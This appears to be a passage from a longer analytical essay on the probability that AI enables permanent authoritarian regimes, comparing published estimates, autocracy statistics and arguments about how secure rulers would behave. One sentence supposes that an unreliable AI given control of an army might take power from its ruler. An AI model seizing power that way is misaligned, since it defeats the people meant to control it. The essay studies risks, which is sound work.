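Partial lock-in also requires the world to stay divided. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) draw on three schools of thought in international relations to argue that it probably won't. They expect global institutions to emerge that make war between states much less likely, hold accepted authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. They aim to show that the risk of human extinction will fall, and they leave open whether these institutions would form a world state or a looser union.

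Realists hold that states compete for security because no authority stands above them. Nuclear weapons led some of them to reconsider, since even a small state could now destroy a large one. James Burnham argued in 1947 that these weapons would lead either to the end of civilisation or to a world empire that monopolised them. Daniel Deudney, a later realist, prefers institutions that keep states distinct but require several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use nuclear weapons.

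Constructivists emphasise ideas such as honour and status. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, sometimes at the expense of their own safety. A state that dominates others has to keep suppressing their demands, and gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it considers inferior. He thinks every arrangement other than a world state will eventually break down, because only a world state could guarantee recognition to everybody. He guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years.

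Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes almost impossible, as it has within the European Union. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and infer that unification is more likely to take centuries than millennia.

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, rejects the conclusion. He argues that powerful states use institutions for their own ends, so other states will not surrender their sovereignty to them, and that oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply to the second point that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyberattacks have already made distance less of an obstacle. They leave the first point for the liberals to answer. This is a significant gap, because a regime determined to rule forever has an especially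 strong reason to keep its sovereignty.

AGI could also weaken the forces that are supposed to unify the world. Wendt's argument depends on people demanding recognition, but a regime might prevent its subjects from rebelling or shape their wishes so that they never demand it. The liberal argument depends on countries needing trade, but robots and AI might make a large country nearly self-sufficient. These theories therefore give some reason to expect unification, but less reason in a world that already contains permanent dictatorships.

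If the world unifies, the effect on a dictatorship that controls only part of it depends on how unification happens. The kind of world state Wendt describes, which gives every citizen full legal recognition, would end the dictatorship. Conquest by the dictatorship would turn partial lock-in into global lock-in. But a union that only prevented wars between its members might guarantee the dictatorship's borders and preserve its share indefinitely.

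A divided world is less likely to stay divided over longer periods. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 50% chance of unifying in each period of 200 years. It then has about a 3% chance of staying divided for 1,000 years and practically no chance of staying divided for a million. On Earth, partial lock-in would almost certainly be temporary unless the pressure to unify faded.

Settling other stars could remove much of that pressure. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a government at one end would wait at least 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Separate regimes that settled the galaxy before the world unified might stay separate for good. If the world unified first, its government could equip every spacecraft with AI systems that enforced its rules, and independent regimes might never leave Earth.

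### When shares freeze, converge or polarise

Shares stay fixed if economies grow at the same rate, or if countries have divided up all the usable resources and nobody can profitably attack. Shares converge if followers can copy the leader's technology before the leader claims the key resources. Output per person then becomes more equal across countries, so a populous but poor autocracy could gain share while a rich one lost it. Shares become more unequal if larger economies grow faster and a bloc with more than half of world output denies its technology to everyone else, or if the first power in space can take far more than its proportional share.

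These conditions can follow one another, and their order affects the result. The table starts with an authoritarian bloc that has 22% of the world's output and population. It assumes that countries divide the solar system according to output, except in the last row, and that defence protects their claims afterwards.

| Order of events | Authoritarian bloc's lasting share |
|---|---|
| Countries divide the solar system before growth accelerates | 22% |
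| Growth accelerates until kt = 1.2 against a united rival, then they divide it | 2% |
| Growth accelerates, followers catch up in output per person, then they divide it | About 22% |
| Growth accelerates until kt = 4.5 against four separate rivals, then they divide it | 78% |
| One power claims everything before the others can launch | 0% or 100% |

An authoritarian bloc that expected to fall behind would want to agree early on how to divide space, while it still had bargaining power. Its rivals could keep its share small by waiting, but only if they stayed united and nobody seized power among them in the meantime.

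## Estimating the probability under each threshold

No permanent dictatorship has ever existed, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past cases. The published probabilities are individual judgements about a subject with few specialists. When Clare wrote his profile, 80,000 Hours knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on stable totalitarianism. The reasoning behind the estimates is therefore more useful than the numbers.

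### Clare's two calculations

Clare's current estimate multiplies three probabilities that cover roughly the next century. He gives a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, will make permanent entrenchment technically possible. If they do, he gives a 25% chance that a leader or group will try to use them for that purpose. If someone tries, he gives a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

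0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

The product is 0.31%, or 1 in 320, which Clare rounds to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

His earlier figure of 1 in 30,000 came from different steps. He gave a 10% chance that someone would at some point invent an AI system that gave its controller a decisive edge. He gave a 3% chance that a totalitarian state would invent it first, or that the first state to invent it would become totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state could use AI to entrench its rule forever. The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

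Before rounding, the current estimate is 104 times the earlier one. Its three inputs are 2.5, 8.3 and 5 times as high as before, but the definitions of all three have changed. The decisive edge used to be part of the first step and is now part of the last. The second step used to concern totalitarian states and now includes any leader or group. The earlier calculation also had no time limit, which by itself should have made its result higher. When 80,000 Hours shared the article on the EA Forum, it said it had already updated the text in response to feedback, but it did not explain the new numbers.

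The figure 0.3% appears in both versions but refers to different events. In the earlier version, it was the chance that a totalitarian regime would gain unprecedented power, whether or not it kept that power. It is now the chance that a regime gains a decisive advantage and becomes permanent.

Clare says he is very uncertain about all three current inputs and invites readers to try their own. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the result can vary widely. If each of the first two could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the third anywhere from 1% to 20%, the result could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%.

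The last input should also be the chance of success in the situations where someone actually tries. Suppose the technology could turn out in two equally likely ways. In one, entrenchment is fairly easy, so there is a 45% chance that someone tries and a 9% chance that an attempt succeeds. In the other, entrenchment is hard, and the chances are 5% and 1%. The averages are 25% and 5%, as in Clare's calculation. But nine out of ten attempts happen where entrenchment is fairly easy, so the average attempt has an 8.2% chance of success, and the overall risk is 0.51% instead of 0.31%.

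### Removing the need to beat every rival

Clare describes four ways that stable totalitarianism could arise. A government could become powerful enough to dominate the world. International institutions could grow stronger and then come under totalitarian control. Someone in a democracy could use AI to dismantle its institutions and become a dictator. Or the rulers of one large country could make their hold on it permanent, which he calls "one country is lost".

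The last step of his calculation includes that fourth possibility only if the rulers also gain a decisive advantage over their rivals. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years without such an advantage.

To include such regimes, it helps to split Clare's 5% in two. Suppose that a ruler who tries has a 50% chance of permanently overcoming every internal threat and, independently, a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals. Together these give 5%. In the other 90% of cases the ruler has no such advantage but might still survive alongside stronger or equal powers. Let r be the chance that those powers never remove the regime or shrink it below the chosen threshold. The chance that an attempt leads to permanent control of at least one large country is then

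0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9r)

More people would also try, since many rulers who would never attempt to dominate the world abolish term limits, jail opponents or take other steps to keep power in their own country. Suppose there is a further 50% chance that nobody aims for world domination but someone tries to make their rule over a large country permanent. That attempt would succeed with probability 0.5r. The table uses Clare's 25% for the technology, and the other numbers in the split are illustrative.

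| Chance that rivals never remove the regime (r) | Permanent control of at least one large country, counting only the attempts in Clare's 25% | Counting attempts confined to one country too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

The chance of global lock-in is 0.3% in every row. If foreign powers always bring down a regime they can reach, partial lock-in adds nothing to that 0.3%. If they rarely do, partial lock-in is many times more likely than global lock-in.

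Because even a small recurring danger is almost certain to end a regime within a million years, r is mostly the chance that the foreign danger fades away. That could happen through defence dominance, treaties that nobody can break or great distances in space. The evidence for defence dominance is too disputed to support a value near 90%, which would require confidence that at least one of these will protect almost any regime. Zero is also hard to defend, because we would have to be confident that all of them will fail. The middle rows are easier to defend, and they put partial lock-in at roughly two to twenty times the probability of global lock-in.

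The value of r should be higher for a shorter period, because a dictatorship with nuclear weapons could plausibly withstand its rivals' hostility for 200 years without being guaranteed to last 200,000.

### Caplan's thousand years

Caplan estimated a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government lasting a thousand years. 80,000 Hours quotes in a note his other estimates, which depend on how the world develops.

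| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening becomes available under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

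In Caplan's estimates, the number of countries matters far more than genetic technology. Futures in which that number does not fall can contribute at most 0.1 percentage points to his 5%, so nearly all of the risk comes from futures in which countries merge or conquer one another. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance that the world becomes a single country.

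Caplan's 0.1% covers only global tyranny. A world of many countries could still have partial lock-in, because several of them might be permanent dictatorships. Keeping the world divided could greatly reduce the chance of global tyranny but leave the chance of a lasting national tyranny unchanged, or even raise it if the alternative was a democratic union.

Caplan's estimate of 5% is about 16 times Clare's 0.31%, but it covers a thousand years rather than a century. If the risk of such a government emerging were constant, Caplan's estimate would be about 0.5% per century, which is fairly close to Clare's. The agreement may be accidental, because neither of them assumes a constant risk. If AGI arrived in the next few decades, most of the danger might fall in a single century. Caplan's 5% would then apply almost entirely to the period Clare considers, and the two would really disagree.

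Caplan's figure should also be somewhat higher because his world government need not be permanent.

### What Althaus's estimate implies

Althaus put the chance that a regime will both keep a non-trivial fraction of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there at perhaps more than 1%. The chance of control alone must be at least as high. If Althaus's estimate is right and only half of the regimes that kept such a fraction would cause suffering on that scale, the chance of control is 2% or more. Althaus gave no date by which this would have to begin.

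For the same kind of regime, starting period and duration, lowering the share of the world that the regime must control can never lower the probability. It would therefore be inconsistent to give a 5% chance of permanent world tyranny but only a 1% chance of permanent tyranny over at least a tenth of the world. Caplan's 5% and Althaus's 1% don't contradict each other, though, because the thousand-year world government in Caplan's forecast might eventually fall, never leave Earth or cause much less suffering than Althaus had in mind.

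### Extrapolating from today's economies

Althaus extrapolates from autocracies' 20–25% of world output to estimate how much of humanity's future they would hold. This doesn't give the probability that they will hold it, because the estimated share could be roughly right even if the chance of any autocracy lasting were tiny.

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. About 74% of the world's people, or 6 billion, live in autocracies. This includes 28% in closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for their leaders or legislators, and 46% in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair.

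The Human Rights Foundation's *Tyranny Tracker* (2026) gives almost the same total, 75%, but divides it differently. Of the 6.1 billion people it counts under authoritarian rule, it classes 3.1 billion as living under hybrid regimes and 3 billion under fully authoritarian ones. V-Dem counts 2.3 billion people in closed autocracies.

Autocracies' share of output is smaller and depends more on how economists measure it. Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026 of $123.6 trillion for world output, $20.7 trillion for China, $4.5 trillion for India and $2.5 trillion for Russia. V-Dem classes all three countries as autocracies, and their combined share of 22% is already within Althaus's range. Nine others (Turkey, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, the Philippines, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Iran) raise the total to about 28%.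 The remaining 80 autocracies, which include Mexico and the smaller Gulf monarchies, would take it above 30%.

These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the autocracies' share substantially, to 46% in 2022. China produces about a fifth of adjusted world output and India 8.5%, according to *The World in PPP* (2026), by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers (EAC-PM). Market rates better reflect what a government can buy abroad, such as advanced chips, while adjusted figures better reflect what it can produce with its own workers and materials.

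So Althaus's 20–25% is too low if it is meant to cover every autocracy V-Dem counts, though it may still be too high for the regimes he was worried about. For example, V-Dem now calls India an electoral autocracy, but Indian voters have removed several national governments, so the country's rulers are far from holding power permanently. India has about 18% of the world's people, and leaving it out would cut the autocracies' share of population from 74% to about 56%.

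| Regimes counted | Share of people | Share of output at market rates |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 autocracies | 74% | More than 30% |
| Closed autocracies | 28% | At least 18% |
| China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and North Korea | 21% | 19% |
| China alone | 17% | 17% |
| Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan | 2% | 0.3% |

The third row contains the countries that Althaus described as a loose alliance. China produces almost nine-tenths of their output, and the other four produce less than 3% of the world total, so an extrapolation from this alliance is mostly a forecast about China. The last row contains the three states that Althaus and his co-authors regard as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. If only such states would cause astronomical suffering, the same method would give them about 0.3% of the future, or 0.5% with the output figure that Althaus and his co-authors use.

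One reader of Althaus's reply doubted that the alliance would last. The reader argued that these governments share no ideology and would probably drift apart if the United States retreated from world affairs, just as the victors of the Second World War drifted apart after beating Germany. Althaus agreed that the alliance was loose, but thought that a common hatred of secular Western democracy might hold it together. Even if he is right, that hatred would not keep the allies together after Western democracy had gone.

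His extrapolation also assumes that autocracies and democracies will grow at the same rate, although they have not done so in the recent past. Adjusted for prices, autocracies' share of world output almost doubled between 1992 and 2022, from 24% to 46%. China's own share rose from 4% to about a fifth over a similar period, enough to account for most of the increase. Capital Economics' *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2025* (2025) found that the share of China and its geopolitical allies fell in 2024, leaving their combined economy less than a third the size of the American bloc's. The share fell partly because some countries withdrew their support for China, and partly because the economies of the United States and its allies grew faster in dollars. If growth accelerates as Davidson describes, autocracies' share could shrink almost to nothing or expand to most of world output.

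Althaus explicitly assumed no reform. Autocracies do reform, and Nord and colleagues estimate that 70% of those that begin to democratise succeed. But only 18 countries, with 5% of the world's people, are now democratising, while 44 countries, with 41%, are becoming more autocratic. AGI might also let a regime suppress reforms that would have succeeded in the past.

Democracies can become autocracies too, and a single large one would add more to the total than all the smaller autocracies combined. The United States produces about 26% of world output. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, although they still class it as an electoral democracy. If it became an autocracy, its output and the 28% produced by the twelve countries above would total 54%. But it would not necessarily join their coalition, and might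 be their strongest enemy.

The GDP extrapolation is best used as a rough starting point for estimating how much of the world autocracies would hold if their borders and relative wealth stopped changing today. That share is somewhere between a sixth and a half, depending on which countries count as autocracies and how one compares prices across countries. The extrapolation gives no reason to expect borders or relative wealth to stop changing.

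### More candidates for a smaller share

The number of candidate regimes matters more for partial lock-in than for world domination, because several regimes can each keep control of part of the world but only one can rule all of it. That number depends on the threshold.

About twenty countries each have more than 1% of the world's people, and V-Dem classifies roughly fourteen of them as autocracies. These include India and China, the only two countries with more than 10%. To reach 50%, a regime would have to conquer or absorb other countries, or its population would have to grow much faster than theirs.

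Suppose each of these autocracies had a 0.5% chance of becoming permanent at its present share. If the chances were independent, there would be a 6.8% chance that at least one of the fourteen succeeded, and a 1% chance that India or China did. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% would therefore make the estimate almost seven times as high. If the regimes' fates were perfectly linked, so that either all succeeded or none did, both chances would be 0.5%. The actual chances are probably between those in these two cases.

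Today's autocracies are also not the only candidates. A coup could turn a democracy into an autocracy, and a country with a small share of the world's population could still gain a large share of output or space. The United States, for instance, has only about 4% of the world's people.

### Evidence since 2024

Clare set his inputs in 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the technology needed for entrenchment is more likely to arrive within the century his estimate covers, and perhaps early in it. His first input should therefore probably be higher than 25%. Doubling it would double the final estimate, to about 0.6%. But a permanent regime would need AI that stayed loyal as well as being capable enough, and more capable AI isn't necessarily more loyal. A ruler who gave unreliable AI control of the army might lose power to it.

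The risk of AI-enabled coups bears on the second input. Davidson has put the chance of such a coup at roughly 10%, while Clare's calculation gives only a 6.25% chance that the technology arrives and someone then tries to use it to entrench their rule. Both figures could be right, because a group might seize power with AI without trying, or being able, to keep it forever. They would conflict if every AI-enabled coup counted as an attempt at entrenchment, since Clare's figure includes failed attempts. Anyone who accepts Davidson's estimate still has a reason to raise Clare's. If the combined chance of the first two steps were 10%, the final result would be 0.5%.

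Readers of Clare's original calculation objected, among other things, that a totalitarian world state might begin as a democracy or a company. The second input in his current calculation allows for this, and recent political data make it more important. Nord and colleagues report that the number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. They also find that the US legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. US elections remained largely unaffected.

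The decline in the constraints V-Dem measures is some evidence for raising the second input, because they are among those that a group planning an AI-enabled coup would need to overcome. But these findings do not show that an American dictatorship is likely. V-Dem's scores rest on the judgements of country experts, and Clare notes that democracy is hard to measure and that claims about its decline are highly politicised. Leaders also often weaken legislatures without abolishing elections.

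It is less clear whether the last input should rise. Davidson thinks half of world output is needed to outgrow everyone else. China has 17%, while the United States and its allies already have more than half. An existing dictatorship may therefore find it harder to gain global control than a group that seized power in the leading democracy and inherited its alliances. But Capital Economics reports that China alone has more industrial output than the United States and its closest allies combined. That lead could matter more than total output if the decisive advantage came from building robots, drones and power stations faster than anyone else.

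Faster progress in AI could raise the chances of both global and partial lock-in, but not necessarily by the same factor. If the leader in AI kept its technology to itself, global control would make up more of the risk. If the technology spread within months, many governments could use it to secure their power at home, but perhaps none could conquer the others.

### A curve instead of a single number

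A forecaster can represent all the thresholds at once with an exceedance curve, which hydrologists use to describe the chance that a flood will reach each possible height. For lock-in, the horizontal axis gives a share of the world, x, from zero to 100%. The curve's height is

G(x) = the chance that some authoritarian regime permanently keeps a share of at least x

The curve never rises as x increases. Its height at 100% is the chance of global lock-in. The difference in height between two values of x is the chance that the largest permanent regime's share falls between them. The area under the curve is the average share that the largest permanent regime will hold, counting it as zero if there is no such regime.

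The next table gives four points on each of three illustrative curves. The curves start from the earlier calculation, including attempts confined to one country, and measure share by population. They also rest on three more assumptions. First, a large country has at least 10% of the world's people. Second, including countries with between 1% and 10% doubles the chance of partial lock-in, to a value between the results for perfectly linked regimes and independent ones. Third, a tenth of the large regimes that become permanent without ruling the world grow to rule at least half the world's people.

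| Share kept permanently | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| At least 10% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| At least 50% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Three people who held these views would all agree with Clare that the chance of global lock-in is 0.3%, but their estimates for a threshold of 1% would be about 7, 18 and 36 times as high. They disagree only about whether foreign powers would eventually remove a regime that did not dominate them, and a single estimate of global risk would not show that disagreement.

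The curves are close together at 50% because few regimes in this example reach that threshold without going on to rule the world. A forecaster who expected a large authoritarian bloc to outgrow its rivals but stop short of world domination would draw a higher curve between 50% and 100%, while one who expected any such bloc to go on to rule the world would draw an almost flat curve over that range.

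The curve also depends on what the share measures. A regime that kept 18% of the world's people while its share of world output fell to 2% would count towards the 10% threshold on a population curve but not on an output curve. A curve for resources in space would need a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the share by ten, because one galaxy is only about 0.000000005% of the galaxies within reach.

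Each duration also needs its own curve, because a regime is more likely to last a century than a million years. Caplan's 5% belongs at the right-hand end of a curve for regimes that last at least a thousand years. Clare's 0.3% belongs at the right-hand end of a lower curve for permanent regimes. Althaus's 1% belongs far to the left on a curve that counts only regimes that cause astronomical suffering.

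## What rulers would do with the share they hold

Two regimes with equal shares can differ enormously in the harm they do, but an exceedance curve ranks them only by how much they hold. The Chinese Communist Party has governed roughly a fifth of humanity since 1949, and that share has changed much less than the party's treatment of people. Under Mao Zedong, its delusional farming policies caused a famine that killed about 30 million people. Since then, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the party has replaced Mao's fanaticism with a pragmatic technocracy that lifted a billion people out of poverty, though it remains authoritarian and enforces ideological conformity.

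### From comfort to deliberate cruelty

The mildest outcome is a population that is rich but powerless. On an 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described an America in which voters elect whoever offers them the best material benefits. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. In her written profile for 80,000 Hours, she suggests that AI could give most people far better living conditions than today's richest enjoy, if the rulers allowed it. But nobody could stop the rulers from later withdrawing those benefits.

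A comfortable society can also miss most of what it could have become. Hadshar imagines the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. If Roman rulers had done this, slavery would still be legal wherever they ruled. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics are especially likely to waste the future because they condemn so much of what others value. A regime that regarded happy digital minds as abominations would never create any. Nobody would suffer from their absence, so how bad this is depends on how much one cares about good lives that never come to exist.

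Systematic oppression is much worse for the people living under it. In North Korea, nearly half the population is malnourished, and the state indoctrinates children from an early age and uses forced labour and torture in political prison camps. Most of this suffering serves some purpose for the rulers, such as deterring dissent or extracting work.

At the far end of the range, rulers create suffering for its own sake, because they enjoy it or believe that their victims deserve it. Technology could increase this kind of cruelty while reducing cruelty that serves a practical purpose. A ruler who uses forced labour to get work done might switch to robots once they were cheaper, but one who wants people to suffer could use the same robots to make more of them suffer.

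Althaus and his co-authors expect deliberate harm to become the main kind. Technology has already greatly reduced deaths from infectious disease and starvation. In a civilisation with almost complete control over nature, how much people suffered would depend mainly on what the powerful wanted.

### Who ends up in power

Seizing absolute power usually takes ruthlessness, so the people who manage it are unlikely to be typical. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that future global dictators are more likely than other people to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He thinks they would be more likely than the average person to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. Althaus and his co-authors call people with high levels of these traits malevolent, and count Stalin, Mao, Hitler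 and Pol Pot among them.

This kind of selection can make a rare trait fairly common among rulers. Suppose that 1% of people are sadists and that a sadist is ten times as likely as anyone else to seize power. About 9% of those who seized power would then be sadists.

The online essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes the fullest case for optimism about absolute rulers. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It accepts that powerful people have worse temperaments than average, but only modestly worse. It argues that most of them care for their children and pets and attempt some charitable work, and that they seem more interested in beating their rivals than in tormenting anyone.

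Power may also change people who begin with good intentions. Hadshar argues that rulers with secure power would be tempted to break their promises whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, since they would face no consequences.

### Rulers with fanatical beliefs

Some rulers commit atrocities out of sincere conviction. Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Malevolent people are mostly selfish, whereas many fanatics would die for their cause. A fanatic's ambitions may also be larger, because someone who believes that all unbelievers deserve punishment has a reason to punish every one, while a selfish sadist might be satisfied with a limited number of victims.

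Althaus and his co-authors attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones. They count fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities in that period. The exceptions were the First World War and the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed. Historians could reasonably classify many of these events differently, since wars and massacres have several causes.

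Althaus and his co-authors doubt that a fanatic with a superintelligent adviser would learn that his beliefs were false and give them up. They imagine the leader of a theocracy who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities, and he might prefer to have his AI reshape the world to fit his scriptures. He might also think that becoming a better person means becoming more devout, so an AI that helped him become who he wished to be could make him worse. MacAskill adds that people may one day be able to edit their own minds, and that a zealot might give himself a faith that no evidence could shake.

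Fanaticism can fade, however. The Chinese Communist Party has more than 100 million members, and Althaus and his co-authors guess that only 5–25% of them are true believers and that most of the rest are careerists. But the party changed course only after Mao died and other people took over. With a government of AI systems faithful to its founder's values, such a change might never happen.

### Surveys about creating hell

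There is little evidence about how many people would want to make others suffer forever. In his reply to Clare, Althaus mentioned a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all sinners. He did not say how many people took part, where they lived or how he recruited them.

Althaus and his co-authors later surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept only 1,084 after excluding people who failed attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty, or gave clearly inconsistent percentages. For example, they excluded anyone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and that 60% deserve unbearable pain forever.

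Participants counted as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement supporting eternal punishment, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people deserve such pain forever. The table shows the percentage of participants who met all three conditions for each statement.

| Statement, in brief | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
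|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Someone answering at random would meet the standard for any one statement about 4% of the time, because three of the seven possible responses counted as agreement, "forever" was one of eleven durations, and almost any position on the percentage slider was at least 1%. Random answers alone therefore can't explain the results.

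Many people who agreed with the statement about hell did not answer the extra questions consistently. In the American and British samples, 18–20% agreed with the statement, close to the pilot's 22%, but no more than 14% gave all three answers. In Pakistan, 51% agreed, 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% gave all three answers. The pilot probably overstated how many people hold this view consistently, although its wording was different and its 22% covered only religious people.

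The larger survey is still weak evidence. Its participants came from online panels that do not represent their countries, and only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks. Some participants may have rushed and answered only to express disapproval of evil. Christianity and Islam also reserve this kind of judgement for God, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build a hell.

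The people who favoured creating hell tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, but they suggest that a process that favours sadists or fanatics would also favour people who want eternal punishment.

Survey answers are usually a poor guide to behaviour, partly because endorsing torture takes much less effort than carrying it out. That difference in effort could shrink if a ruler only had to tell an AI what he wanted. Some officials may already have acted on such beliefs. In his reply to Clare, Althaus cited reports that senior Iranian officials had ordered the rape of female prisoners before execution to keep them out of heaven.

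### The case that secure rulers would be mild

Rulers have often mistreated people for profit. Leopold's agents brutalised the Congolese for rubber. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that Russian nobles also exploited their serfs mainly for money, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced financial ruin. A ruler with superintelligent AI and unlimited machine labour would gain nothing by exploiting people. He could make his subjects richer than kings while giving up very little, so he would need only a little benevolence to do it.

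Rulers can also be cruel out of fear, and a secure hold on power could remove that fear. Most monarchs in history risked torture or death for themselves and their families if they lost power.

Better advice could also prevent disasters like Mao's famine. Dictators' advisers have strong reasons to flatter them, but a loyal AI could tell them the truth. The same author suggests that famines from mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that rulers accepted as a side effect. This is hard to believe for the past two centuries, because Althaus et al. attribute about 153 million deaths from mass violence to totalitarian regimes, roughly five times the toll of Mao's famine. Good advice might have saved tens of millions of lives, but much of the killing was intentional.

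The essay's most unusual claim is that secure power "purifies" people. The author argues that a ruler would have centuries to reflect, with an honest AI to consult and critics he had no reason to fear. Few people could hold a grudge for that long, and most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. The author's rough guess is a 90–99% chance that one person's lasting control of superintelligent AI would lead to good or very good results, and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. The author says that hardly anyone has studied the question closely, and that the essay's account of serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models.

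Caplan believes the worst twentieth-century regimes were far more brutal than they needed to be to stay in power. This is a serious objection to the argument from fear because, if he is right, greater security would not have made those regimes much gentler.

Several of the worst rulers had also formed their beliefs before they had any power to lose. Hitler set out his racial hatred in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. An optimist could reply that neither man had ever lived in safety and comfort, so nobody knows whether centuries of both would have changed them.

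Abundance also leaves some desires unsatisfied. In an online discussion of his essay, Althaus agreed that contests over status could become more common as material goods become less scarce, because one person can gain status only if another loses it. A ruler who had everything else might still want people to grovel. Althaus also expects future disagreements to be less about practical matters such as jobs and more about ultimate values, on which fanatics refuse to compromise.

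Hadshar considers similar reasons for hope. She adds that someone might take power reluctantly, as the lesser evil in a dangerous race to build AI, and then use it well. She finds none of these arguments particularly compelling but thinks they deserve some weight.

The optimistic arguments work best for rulers who are greedy, frightened or badly informed, which probably describes most dictators. They work less well for sadists and committed fanatics, because security would free such rulers to do what they already wanted. Secure power could therefore make the typical ruler milder and the worst rulers even more dangerous.

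### Populations designed to be loyal

MacAskill thinks that most of the population under a permanent dictatorship after AGI is unlikely to secretly hate the regime, because the dictator could fill the country with subjects designed to approve of him.

Such a society would be better than a police state because it could do without informers and prison camps, and its people could say what they thought. If their lives went well and they were glad to be alive, someone who cares only about happiness might find little wrong with it.

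A ruler who could design his workers could make them loyal without making them happy. They might suffer constantly and still believe that serving him was right. Protest and flight give outsiders some idea of how bad conditions are in an ordinary dictatorship, but a designed population might never protest or flee, however bad its conditions became.

Many people would object to a ruler creating minds built to admire him, even if those minds were happy. Unlike a child whose parents teach her to admire the president, they could not grow up to change their minds. People who value autonomy may think this is a deeper kind of domination than surveillance, which still leaves people free to disagree in private. The question is harder for someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants, since the ruler would have chosen the wants too.

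Designing subjects to be loyal would also remove a source of moral progress. MacAskill suggests that societies may improve partly because children don't fully inherit their parents' views. Subjects built to share the ruler's values would never discover his mistakes, even ones he might have wanted to correct.

The first designed generation would also have to live alongside people born before it. A ruler could wait for the older people to die, but an impatient one might kill or imprison them. A fanatic who valued punishment might not want everyone to be loyal. Althaus and his co-authors describe "purity spirals", as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror, where members of a movement compete to prove their commitment and keep widening the definition of an enemy. Such a movement could go on accusing people of treason after every real opponent was gone.

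Whether designed loyalty is better than surveillance depends mainly on what the ruler does with it. It could be a great improvement for people who would otherwise live in terror, but it protects the future less well because it removes the people who might have objected.

### When other powers remain

Most of the case for mild rule assumes that the ruler has no rivals. A regime that controls only part of the world could face no threat from its own people and still fear its neighbours. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that competition makes rulers worse, and that several rival rulers with powerful AI are more dangerous than a single one.

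North Korea shows how such fear can harm a population. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that it spends around 25% of its output on its armed forces and nuclear programme, money that could otherwise feed people. Rivalry can also lead to foolish decisions. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in meat production. A regional party chief then claimed he could triple his region's output, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years.

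Foreign rivals do not always side with a regime's victims. During the Cold War the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile because it feared the spread of communism. In a divided future, free countries could similarly support a cruel regime because it opposed a stronger enemy.

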